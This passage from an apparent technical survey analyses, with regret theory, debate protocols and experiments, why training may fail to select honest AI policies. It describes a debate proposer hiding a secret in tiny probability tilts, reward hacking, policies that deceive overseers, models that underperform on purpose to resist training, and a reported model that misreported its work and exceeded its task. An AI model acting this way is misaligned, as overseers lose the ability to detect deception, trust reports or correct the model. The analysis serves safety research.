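The example with random errors can be turned into one where the class lacks the true judge. Suppose the correct answer is different for a random third of the questions, while every rule in the class gives the same answer to all of them. The judge is now always right, but the players see the same uninformative verdicts as before. The best policy in the class is wrong on a third of the questions, and any learner is wrong on half. Over 3,000 questions that is 1,000 falsehoods against 1,500, and the difference grows in proportion to the number of questions. An ordinary online learner that observed the correct answers would approach the best policy in its class. In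 debate, even that agnostic guarantee can be unattainable when the class lacks the true judge.

### More than one honest way to win

An equilibrium in which every answer is correct may still leave the proposer free to choose among arguments. If the two-by-two game is given another row, for an honest argument that is worded to serve some other purpose and also wins 80% of the time, then every mixture of the two honest rows is an equilibrium strategy. All of these mixtures have the same regret on wins and losses.

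Holland and colleagues study this freedom in an older debate protocol. The proposer reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and the critic may challenge any report. The judge settles a challenge by sampling and tolerates a small error. For the least sensitive computations, the tolerance is 1/600, and each check takes tens of millions of samples.

Suppose the true probability is one half at each of a million steps, and the proposer wants to pass on a secret yes or no. It reports 0.501 at every step for yes and 0.499 for no. Both reports are within the tolerance, so the critic gains nothing by challenging them. The recorded steps then contain about 501,000 ones for yes or 499,000 for no, with a standard deviation of 500. Anyone who knows the code can read the secret correctly about 98% of the time, and the judge's verdict is unaffected.

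As a countermeasure, Holland and colleagues let the critic also check for persistent discrepancies across a sliding window of rounds, which can reveal a tilt too small to detect at one step. The check requires extra work from the judge and reduces how much a proposer can leak by this method, but it does not cover other ways of choosing among honest arguments.

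## Whether a larger class brings back an honest comparator

If every policy that training can reach sometimes asserts a falsehood, training a larger model may help, because more parameters mean more policies and one of the new ones may be honest. This is worthwhile as long as the overseer's verdicts are right. But if some policies can deceive the overseer, training may fail to select an honest policy even when the larger class contains one.

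### What the larger class costs

Suppose the engineering firm's developer has three classes, each containing the next smaller one:

$$\Pi_1 \subset \Pi_2 \subset \Pi_3.$$

The best policy in a small class is still available in a larger one, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise as the class grows. This holds for any questions and any loss function. It applies at least roughly to neural networks, because a wide network can copy a narrow one by setting its extra weights to zero.

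A larger class increases the estimation error. Hedge's limit on regret per question is $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, which depends on the number of policies $N$ only through its logarithm. After a million questions, the limit is 0.19% for a thousand policies, 0.26% for a million and 0.37% for a trillion. Moving from a thousand policies to a trillion therefore adds less than 0.2 percentage points, and the overall guarantee improves if the best policy's dishonesty rate falls by more than that.

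Real networks have far more than a trillion settings. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and Hedge's limit on regret drops below 100% per question only after about 44 billion questions. Trained networks learn from much less data than that, so counting their settings probably exaggerates the regret that a larger class adds. But then the evidence that the added regret is small comes from experience with trained networks, not from the regret theorem.

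The developer may also not know in advance which class is worth using. Not knowing adds little regret if each verdict reveals the right answer, as it does for yes-or-no questions. The learner can run one copy of Hedge per class, plus a top-level Hedge that treats the three copies as its policies. The top level adds at most $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}T\ln 3}$ to the regret against each class, or about 740 falsehoods in a million questions.

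Free-text answers are harder, because a verdict of "false" does not tell the learner which of the $K$ possible answers was right. For a single class, an algorithm called Exp4 achieves a regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that no learner can match this for every class in a nested series at once. The learner has to pick a number $C$ and accept a regret against class $m$ of order

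$$\max\left\{C, \frac{\ln N_m}{C}\right\}\sqrt{KT},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the number of classes. If it picks $C$ to do as well as possible against the smallest class, its regret against the largest is $\sqrt{\ln N_3/\ln N_1}$ times the best achievable. For a thousand and a trillion policies, that factor is 2. The reason, roughly, is that the learner can find out whether the larger class has a better policy only by trying answers that the small class's best policy would not give, and each trial may be a mistake. When the questions do not react to the learner, the proof covers only proper learners, so an improper one might avoid the penalty.

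Searching a larger class also takes more computation, even with gradient-based training. A network with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the computation per example, so on a fixed compute budget it can be trained on only about a tenth of the data. If estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the smaller sample alone roughly triples it.

Even with these costs, the case for a larger class is good whenever the small one has a shortfall of several percent.

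### What falls is judged loss

The argument so far has assumed correct verdicts. Training actually minimises judged loss, and we can work out how that relates to dishonesty by sorting a policy's answers. Let $D$ be the policy's dishonesty rate and $J$ its judged loss, here the share of answers that the overseer marks false. Let $U$ be the share of answers that are false but pass, and $F$ the share that the overseer marks false although they assert no falsehood. The falsehoods that the overseer catches make up $J-F$ of all answers, and those it misses make up $U$, so

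$$D = J - F + U \le J + U.$$

True dishonesty is at most judged loss plus undetected dishonesty. For a low-regret learner, $J$ is close to the lowest judged loss in the class, which gives

$$D_{\text{learner}} \le \min_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi) + \frac{r(T)}{T} + U_{\text{learner}}.$$

A larger class lowers the first term or leaves it alone, and it raises the second slightly. The regret theorem puts no limit on the third. Suppose the developer's three classes contain a thousand, a million and a trillion policies, with these invented rates:

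| Class | Policy | Judged loss | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand policies | Lowest judged loss | 12% | 10% |
| A million policies | Lowest judged loss | 6% | 2% |
| A trillion policies | Lowest judged loss | 3% | 8% |
| A trillion policies | A different policy | 4% | 1% |

Judged loss necessarily falls at every step. Dishonesty falls from 10% to 2% and then rises to 8%, so a developer who extrapolated from the two smaller classes would badly underestimate dishonesty in the largest.

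The policy with 3% judged loss and 8% dishonesty has an undetected share of at least 5%. Over a million questions, it asserts 80,000 falsehoods, and the overseer catches at most 30,000 of them. The policy with 1% dishonesty asserts only 10,000 falsehoods, but the overseer wrongly marks at least 30,000 of its other answers as false, perhaps because some true answers are surprising.

The larger class has thus brought back an almost honest comparator, but low regret pulls the learner away from it. Over a million questions, the almost honest policy gives 10,000 more bad verdicts than the minimiser, while Hedge's regret limit is about 3,700. If the learner divides its time between the two, it can use the almost honest policy in at most 37% of rounds, so its dishonesty rate is at least 5.4%. Over 100,000 questions, the limit of about 1,180 would still have let it use the almost honest policy throughout,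 so more data forces this learner to be less honest.

Choosing among the classes by their results does not help, since the two-level Hedge described above would settle on the largest. A somewhat better overseer would help a great deal. If the minimiser's undetected share is exactly 5%, an overseer who caught more than a fifth of those falsehoods would raise the minimiser's judged loss above 4%, and the almost honest policy would then have the lower judged loss.

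Enlarging the class never raises its lowest judged loss, but it never lowers its largest undetected share. The statistical argument for a larger class is based only on the judged loss. It holds if the overseer misses at most a share $u$ for every policy in the class, because $u$ then replaces $U_{\text{learner}}$ in the bound.

### How the set of policies decides whether a proxy is safe

Judged loss is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when improving a proxy can make the true goal worse. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable relative to a set of policies if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. The two policies from the largest class in the table are such a pair.

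Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic. The proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot's battery lasts for only one room, the same proxy is unhackable, because no remaining policy is better for the owner than cleaning the attic. A better battery therefore makes the robot more useful but also makes the proxy hackable.

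A larger set keeps every pair of policies that the smaller set had, so enlarging a class can make a proxy hackable but cannot make a hackable proxy unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is almost unavoidable on any set that contains some policy together with all slight variations of it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant. This is because the expected reward of a policy is a linear function of its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions point in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and a set with all slight variations contains that step. Discarding policies with poor proxy scores doesn't help, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best score still include some policy together with all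 its slight variations.

For finite sets of policies, they found that an unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's condition to require that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The original version fails when there are only two policies, because any proxy that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true reward completely or reverses it. The corrected theorem shows only that some such proxy exists, not that the overseer's verdicts are one.

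Network size probably matters here because a small network cannot change its behaviour in one situation without changing it in many others. A larger one can adjust its behaviour in more situations independently, so its set of policies is closer to the kind the main theorem covers.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, and arguably too strict. It counts a pair of policies even if training would never find either one, even though a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward does no harm if it is never found. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward, and shows that the repaired reward is not hackable for those two. This property is weaker, but it's closer to what a developer needs to know before replacing one model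 with another.

### Predicting the overseer

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, gives one reason why a larger class would contain a policy that does well by deceiving the overseer. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. One network predicts what the cameras will show, and developers train another, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People label the training examples after watching the footage.

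Two different reporters fit those labels. A direct translator reports what the prediction network has inferred about the vault, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage. They agree whenever the footage shows the vault accurately. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

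If people label some of these deceptive cases wrongly, the simulator has the lower judged loss. Suppose the overseer is wrong about 1% of questions, always in a way a simulator could predict. Over a million questions, an honest policy gets 10,000 bad verdicts and a perfect simulator gets none. In a class of a trillion policies, Hedge's regret limit of about 3,700 then rules out following the honest policy all the time. If the overseer is wrong on only 0.1% of questions, the difference in bad verdicts is 1,000, and the bound allows following either policy.

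Class size matters because simulating a person requires a good model of how people reason from evidence, which a small network may be too small to contain. The translator's job may also get harder as the prediction network becomes more sophisticated, because it has to connect concepts that are less and less like human ones, while the people the simulator imitates stay the same.

One reply is to give the labellers AI assistance so that fewer tricks work on them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu answered that training may then produce a simulator of the assisted labeller. They are right in the worst case, but the arithmetic above suggests that assistance could still help a lot, since a simulator gains nothing on questions where the labeller is right.

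Another reply is that a penalty on computation or complexity might favour the translator, because the simulator must reconstruct a person's reasoning for every question, while the translator can reuse what the prediction network has already worked out. The report considers such penalties and constructs cases in which they still favour the simulator. These cases matter to its search for a method that works even in the worst case, but experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary training would produce a simulator.

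### Experiments on policy size

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied model size most widely. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained networks of different sizes, with parameter counts spanning a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored them on the true reward. The true reward fell as size increased in five of the nine cases. In four of these it dropped abruptly at a certain size as the networks' behaviour changed, which they call a phase transition.

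In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway by slowing the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

The glucose case is less convincing as an example of harm. The proxy was the patient's health risk, which the larger networks reduced. The true reward was the cost of treatment to a poorer patient, which rose because the larger networks gave more insulin. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks also did better on the true score, because they flew more skilfully.

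Only the network changed in each comparison, so this is fairly direct evidence about the class. The larger networks could presumably still represent the small networks' merging policy, but the proxy no longer favoured it. However, the same decline appeared when Pan and colleagues trained an Atari agent for longer on another proxy, and longer training extends the search without adding policies to the class. Training may also search better with larger networks, and the experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of a larger class.

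Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found almost no effect of policy size. They worked with language models and replaced the human overseer with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its verdicts on pairs of answers trained smaller proxy reward models, and the policy then learned from a proxy. They measured how far training had moved the policy from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

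$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The formula fails very close to $d=0$. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a score of $\beta d^*$. At $e$ times that distance, the gold score is back where it started. The decline after the peak is what *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as overoptimization: more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

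Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Both peaked at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, which indicates how far a policy exploits the proxy. The size of the reward model made a clear difference. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so the peak came later and was higher. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raise it from 1.36 to 1.79.

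This result is weaker evidence against a size effect than it may seem. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, and call for a closer look. Both policies also started from models already trained to imitate human answers, and further training moved them a limited distance. The set of policies that such training can reach may depend more on the starting point than on the number of parameters. The gold model stood in for human judgement, not for the truth, so the experiment could not detect a policy that deceived the gold model itself.

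*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also has an encouraging result for continual retraining. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ stages and trains a new reward model on fresh verdicts at each stage, then under simplifying assumptions $\ln d$ in the formula becomes $\ln(d/k)$, and the peak moves $k$ times further out. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some maximum $k$. Fresh verdicts correct the reward model's errors but not the overseer's.

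A newer experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), covered a wider range of sizes, training policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against reward models that generate their verdicts as text. When the reward model gave only its answer, larger policies scored higher on a learned reference judge. When the reward model reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. This fits the idea that larger policies start exploiting a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment does not identify the cause. It also does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who located the peak by distance from the starting policy, not by training step.

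*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that when a policy is trained directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without a reward model, models with less capacity rely more on simple features such as the length of an answer. A larger policy class may therefore replace crude errors, which an overseer notices easily, with subtler ones.

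*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that the training signal can be at fault. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that imitates human ratings. Every model tested had 7 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show an effect of size. The test subjects had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program, and could earn a bonus for being right.

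| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The models had learned to invent convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the few tests people thought of. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the evaluator's tests. RLHF therefore raised $U$. For a model that is wrong half the time, acceptance rates like those in the first row would raise undetected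 errors from about 21% to 33% of all answers.

When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The architecture was the same, so the class already contained better policies, and the imperfect reward had led training away from them.

### Honesty and scale since 2025

In the MASK results described earlier, models trained with more compute were more accurate but stood by their beliefs less often. But training compute isn't the same as class size, because a developer can train the same architecture with more compute. The models also differed in their developers and later training. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning.

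Part of the trend may come from how MASK scores answers. MASK doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model has no consistent belief or evades the question. Larger models know more facts, so they have more opportunities to lie. They may also be better at following instructions, and the pressure to lie often takes the form of a request. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of request, including inventing statistics and continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods.

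The results for individual models are more informative about training. The rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. DeepSeek-V3 lied in 53.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 42.9%. Because both were built from the same base model, the difference comes from later training and from R1 reasoning before it answers. Neither rate is close to zero, so the comparison doesn't show that the class contains an honest policy.

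Such trends have also reversed before. Ren and colleagues recount that larger early language models scored worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because they repeated the misconceptions more often. Among still larger models, scores improved with size. A developer who had extrapolated from the early models would have been as wrong as the one in the three-class example, but in the opposite direction.

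Work from 2026 mostly agrees that scale alone does not produce honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a MASK experiment in which about 83% yielded to pressure. Models of similar size and accuracy differed widely between families, which again suggests that data and training choices matter. The same summary warns that stronger reasoning may help a model deceive more skilfully, whereas *Think Before You Lie* (2026) argues that reasoning leads to honesty. Both claims can be true if reasoning helps a model pursue whatever its training rewarded. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) argues that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models. If so, a bigger model's first error may do more damage over a long answer, even if it errs less often at the start.

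In the most recent case, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two of OpenAI's own safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not name. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was nevertheless more capable at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope against letting it push through obstacles.

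Capability rose and honesty fell in this case, but the published accounts do not give the size of either model, so it is not evidence about scale. OpenAI's plans suggest that it blames the training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. If that produces a model that reports its work accurately, the class contained such a policy all along. Better scores on OpenAI's tests would not be enough to show this alone, because the new model may have become more honest or only better at satisfying the overseer.

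## Measuring the shortfall and guaranteeing safety despite it

Every bound so far includes the dishonesty rate of the best policy in the class, but that rate can't be derived from any regret theorem. A developer can estimate it only with trusted labels, which are verdicts from a method that no policy in the class can fool. At the engineering firm, a trusted label might come from a load test or from two engineers who independently rework a calculation.

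### An upper bound from a clean audit

The best policy in a class is at least as honest as any policy that training has found, so an audit of one trained assistant limits the shortfall of its whole class. Suppose the developer freezes an assistant, draws $n$ of its answers at random and has them checked, and none is false. If its true dishonesty rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean audit is $(1-p)^n$. This chance drops below 5% when

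$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the audit finds no false answers among 10,000, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of false answers is below 0.03%. If it finds 300, the upper limit is about 3.3%.

In the earlier example, Christiano's low-stakes goal required a dishonesty rate below 0.1% over a million questions. An audit of about 3,000 answers that finds no dishonest ones would show this. Over 100 million questions, the rate must be below 0.01%, and the audit would need about 30,000 answers, again with no dishonest ones.

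The developer must choose the assistant before the audit. If they audit 1,000 saved versions on the same 10,000 questions and report the cleanest, the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%, because one version in a thousand may have been lucky. The audited answers should also come from real work and be chosen after the assistant has given them. Otherwise, a model that recognises a test could behave better in the audit than on the job. The developer must also report how often the assistant declined, since an assistant could pass any audit by declining every question.

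### Why failed searches give no lower bound

Suppose the best assistant the developer can train answers 3% of questions falsely. The policy class may still contain a much better policy, because some of that 3% may come from estimation and optimization error. Ten more training runs with the same method and the same result would add little evidence that the class contains nothing better.

A lower bound has to cover every policy in the class, including those far from any that training produced. The trigram argument did this with two prompts that the model could not distinguish under any setting of its weights. The firm can use a similar argument without knowing anything about the network. Staff at different sites sometimes type the same question, such as "Is the north footing finished?", when the right answers differ. An assistant that receives only the text must treat these questions alike.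 If trusted labels show that 6% of questions fall into such groups, and that each group is split evenly between yes and no, every policy that must answer is wrong on at least 3% of all questions. Adding the site name to the input would help, but using a larger network would not.

Training error gives another lower bound on the best policy's error rate, but only if training finds the policy that best fits a set of trusted labels. That policy makes no more errors on those labels than the best policy in the class does, so if it errs on 2.8% of 100,000 examples, the best policy's true error rate is probably at least 2.7%. Nobody can confirm that gradient-based training found the best fit, however. The bound is also useless if the network is large enough to memorise the 100,000 answers, because its training error would then be near zero.

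### Exploration guarantees

A failed search for an honest policy is even less informative under reinforcement learning, because training raises the probability only of outputs that the model produced and the overseer liked. If the model uses an honest strategy once in a million attempts, the strategy has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in 100,000 training attempts.

A model might neglect a strategy by accident, or it might avoid it on purpose to keep training from reinforcing it. Researchers call deliberate avoidance exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want developers to obtain an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model is not missing out on high reward from strategies it has not tried. They argue that if the reward signal is mostly trustworthy, a developer only has to show that the model is not missing much reward, without having to define or detect scheming.

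If a single assistant underperforms on purpose, its policy class looks worse than it is. The developer measures a 3% dishonesty rate, attributes it to the architecture, and accepts it as the minimum, when better training might have lowered it. In debate, deliberate underperformance can cause the opposite error. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes a debater that could find the counterargument to a flawed claim but avoids doing so, which leads to a wrong conclusion. A developer who used the debate's verdicts as labels would then underestimate the dishonesty rate.

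In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform in specific ways. These models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while maintaining their performance on related tasks. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. These results show that the failure is possible, but not that a frontier model has resisted training without researchers teaching it to.

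Some of the proposed tests need little beyond ordinary training tools:

- **Sampling a trusted model many times.** If a weaker, trusted model solves 80% of a set of problems when it gets 32 attempts at each, a stronger model that stays at 70% after long training is probably not doing its best. The test has no force on problems beyond the weaker model's reach.
- **Training one debater against a frozen opponent.** If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it had probably not been leaving good strategies unused. The debater in training must explore properly itself, however, and two copies of one model might avoid the same strategies.
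- **Training a predictor of the returns to exploration.** The developer uses it to estimate whether the model has run out of high-reward options to try.

Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a real guarantee a major gap in their argument, and they expect that providing one will also require new techniques for examining a model's internals. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau suggests testing whether a model's performance holds up when researchers perturb its weights, but says they are "pretty far" from training algorithms that come with such evidence.

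Supervised training on trusted labels is probably less vulnerable to exploration hacking, because it raises the probability of the right answer whether or not the model would have produced that answer itself. For questions with known answers, the developer should therefore try supervised training before concluding that the policy class is causing the shortfall.

### Where no trusted labels exist

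For questions whose answers nobody can check in time, Buhl and colleagues replace labels with a proof that debate gives the same results as their hypothetical procedure for examining every argument. The developer then has to show that this procedure finds the truth. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing human judgement with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but they warn that the results may not carry over to fields without known answers.

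A developer can detect some false answers without labels by checking whether the assistant contradicts itself. If the assistant says that a beam is safe and also that its load exceeds the limit, at least one statement is false. Suppose the developer draws pairs of questions whose answers constrain each other, and the assistant contradicts itself on 4% of the pairs. Then at least 2% of its answers are false. This lower bound applies only to the policy tested, not to the whole class. The check gives no corresponding upper bound, because a policy's false answers can be perfectly consistent with each other.

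UK AISI also suggests training for consistency. It cites a method that nearly matches supervised training by making a model's labels predict one another and avoid contradictions. The method works best on short problems with obvious variants to compare. It is unknown whether consistency on any fixed number of questions is enough for overall consistency, or whether such training can correct a model that starts out misaligned.

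When none of these methods gives an estimate, declining to answer is safest. Prover-estimator debate declines to answer questions whose arguments are unstable. The methods that follow let the learning algorithm decline, stop or ask, so a bound can hold even if every policy that answers freely is sometimes dishonest.

### Stopping when plausible policies disagree

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that copies an expert and may stop partway through a job. Suppose the assistant has a senior engineer's complete records from British projects and is about to work in Norway. For the Norwegian projects it has only the situations she faced, without her decisions. If the class contains her policy, the method works as follows:

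1. Keep every policy that matches all of her recorded decisions, and choose one of them to act.
2. Choose a small group of the others as validators.
3. Let the acting policy work until a validator would do something different, and then stop.

The danger is that the engineer's policy departs from the acting policy before any validator does. Suppose we draw $K$ validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution over policies. By symmetry, the challenger is the first to disagree with the acting policy with probability at most $1/(K+1)$. Using a minimax argument, we can then choose validators in a way that works on average against every remaining policy, including the engineer's. With $n$ records from each country, the chance of stopping on a British project and the extra loss on a Norwegian one both shrink roughly like $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$. The extra loss is measured as a fraction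 of the largest possible loss in a job, and the length of the job does not otherwise matter.

If the class does not contain her policy, step 1 may leave nothing. Goel and colleagues then measure the shortfall by a quantity $\Delta$. For each policy, they take the probability that it departs from the expert at least once during a job, in whichever environment this is more likely. $\Delta$ is the smallest such probability in the class. The revised algorithm acts on the policy that departs least often from the demonstrations. It chooses validators that may also contradict the demonstrations, but charges them a penalty for it, at a rate $\Lambda$. With unlimited data, the bounds become

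$$\text{stopping rate} \le (K+1)\Delta + \frac{1}{\Lambda}, \qquad \text{extra loss} \le (1+\Lambda)\Delta + \frac{1}{K}.$$

Adding validators makes a late stop less likely, but each one is imperfect and can cause a needless stop. Setting $\Lambda = K$ makes the limits on needless stops and extra loss equal, and the best choice, $K \approx 1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, gives about $\Delta + 2\sqrt{\Delta}$ for both. The limit on needless stops is then 2% of jobs when $\Delta$ is 0.01%, 21% when it is 1%, and about 38% when it is 3%. The limit on extra loss is the same percentage of the worst possible loss.

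This is a weak guarantee for the shortfalls in our example, and it gets weaker as jobs get longer. If the best policy has an independent 3% chance of departing from the engineer on each answer, it departs at least once in 95% of jobs with 100 answers, and the bound is vacuous. The method also cannot detect an error that all the plausible policies share, since they don't disagree about it. The term $\Delta$ in the loss bound accounts for such errors.

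Goel and colleagues tried a simplified version of the algorithm on a simulated lunar lander that had learned from landings without wind. With three validators, it handed over control rarely in calm conditions and much more often in wind. The experiment did not vary the shortfall, so it does not test the bound for a class that lacks the expert. Goel and colleagues also leave open how to run the revised algorithm efficiently.

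### Asking a mentor

An assistant that may ask a mentor for help can finish the job instead of stopping. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study irreparable mistakes. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it throughout the run. The assistant never sees the payoffs, and it learns what the mentor would do only in the rounds when it asks.

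Under the assumption of local generalization, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. This assumption alone does not guarantee safety. For example, an assistant might face a million situations spread over 10,000 equal sections, each with its own right action, but ask only 1,000 questions. It then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. With $L = 1$ and situations on a scale from 0 to 1, each wrong guess adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. But about half the guesses are wrong, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it. In general, any learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can face problems where it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

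Safety becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a small Littlestone dimension. The algorithm combines two rules:

1. Run Hedge over the class, ask the mentor at random intervals, and lower the weight of policies that disagree with her.
2. Before acting, look for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action that Hedge proposes. If there is none, ask her.

The first rule limits how often the assistant departs from the mentor, and the second limits how much harm each departure can do. If a situation has $n$ numerical features, the added risk of catastrophe over a run of $T$ rounds shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions to the mentor grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and constants. Over a million rounds, this gives an added risk of about 1% and 100,000 questions with one feature, and about 50% and 720,000 questions with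 ten. A language model's input has thousands of features, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle but doesn't give a usable rate.

The mentor's policy is assumed to be in the class, so an honest mentor makes the class realizable. Without that assumption, the second rule still works because it depends only on what the mentor did nearby, but the first rule does not. Suppose the best policy in the class departs from the mentor in 3% of a million rounds. With one feature, the algorithm's settings limit the risk of each departure to 1 in 10,000, but 30,000 departures could bring the expected number of catastrophes to 3. The assistant could require closer precedents, but it would have to ask in nearly every round to bring the total risk down to 1%.

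Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a Bayesian version in 2021. The assistant assigns a probability to each of many models of the mentor and considers the most probable ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the mentor the rest of the time. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives 40% and 60%, the assistant takes A 40% of the time, takes B 30% of the time, and asks 30% of the time. As long as the true model of the mentor is among those considered, the assistant is never more likely to take an action on its own than she would be.

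If the assistant's list of models includes the true model of the mentor, keeping it there is not hard. Suppose the assistant starts with a million equally probable models and considers every model whose probability stays above 1 in 100 million. By Ville's inequality, a standard result on Bayesian updating, the true model then has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping out. But if no model is right, the probability concentrates on the one that predicts the mentor best on average. Once the other models drop out, there is no disagreement left to make the assistant ask the mentor, so it confidently repeats the remaining model's mistakes.

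Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian methods partly because the prior must contain the true model or a good approximation to it. But these methods can do more than match the mentor. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can approach the best possible reward with an imperfect mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

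### Calibrated conservatism

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, require a harmless fallback in every situation, such as passing the question to an engineer, and a panel of overseers who score every other action differently from the fallback. No member of the class has to be good. The overseers may be weaker than the agent, and they don't have to agree on which action is best.

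Let $U(a)$ be the agent's own score for action $a$, and let the penalty $P(a)$ be the sum, over all the overseers, of the difference between their scores for $a$ and for the fallback. The agent takes the action with the highest value of $U(a) - \lambda P(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. After each round, a controller observes the loss $\ell_t$ and adjusts the caution towards a target loss rate $b$:

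$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - b).$$

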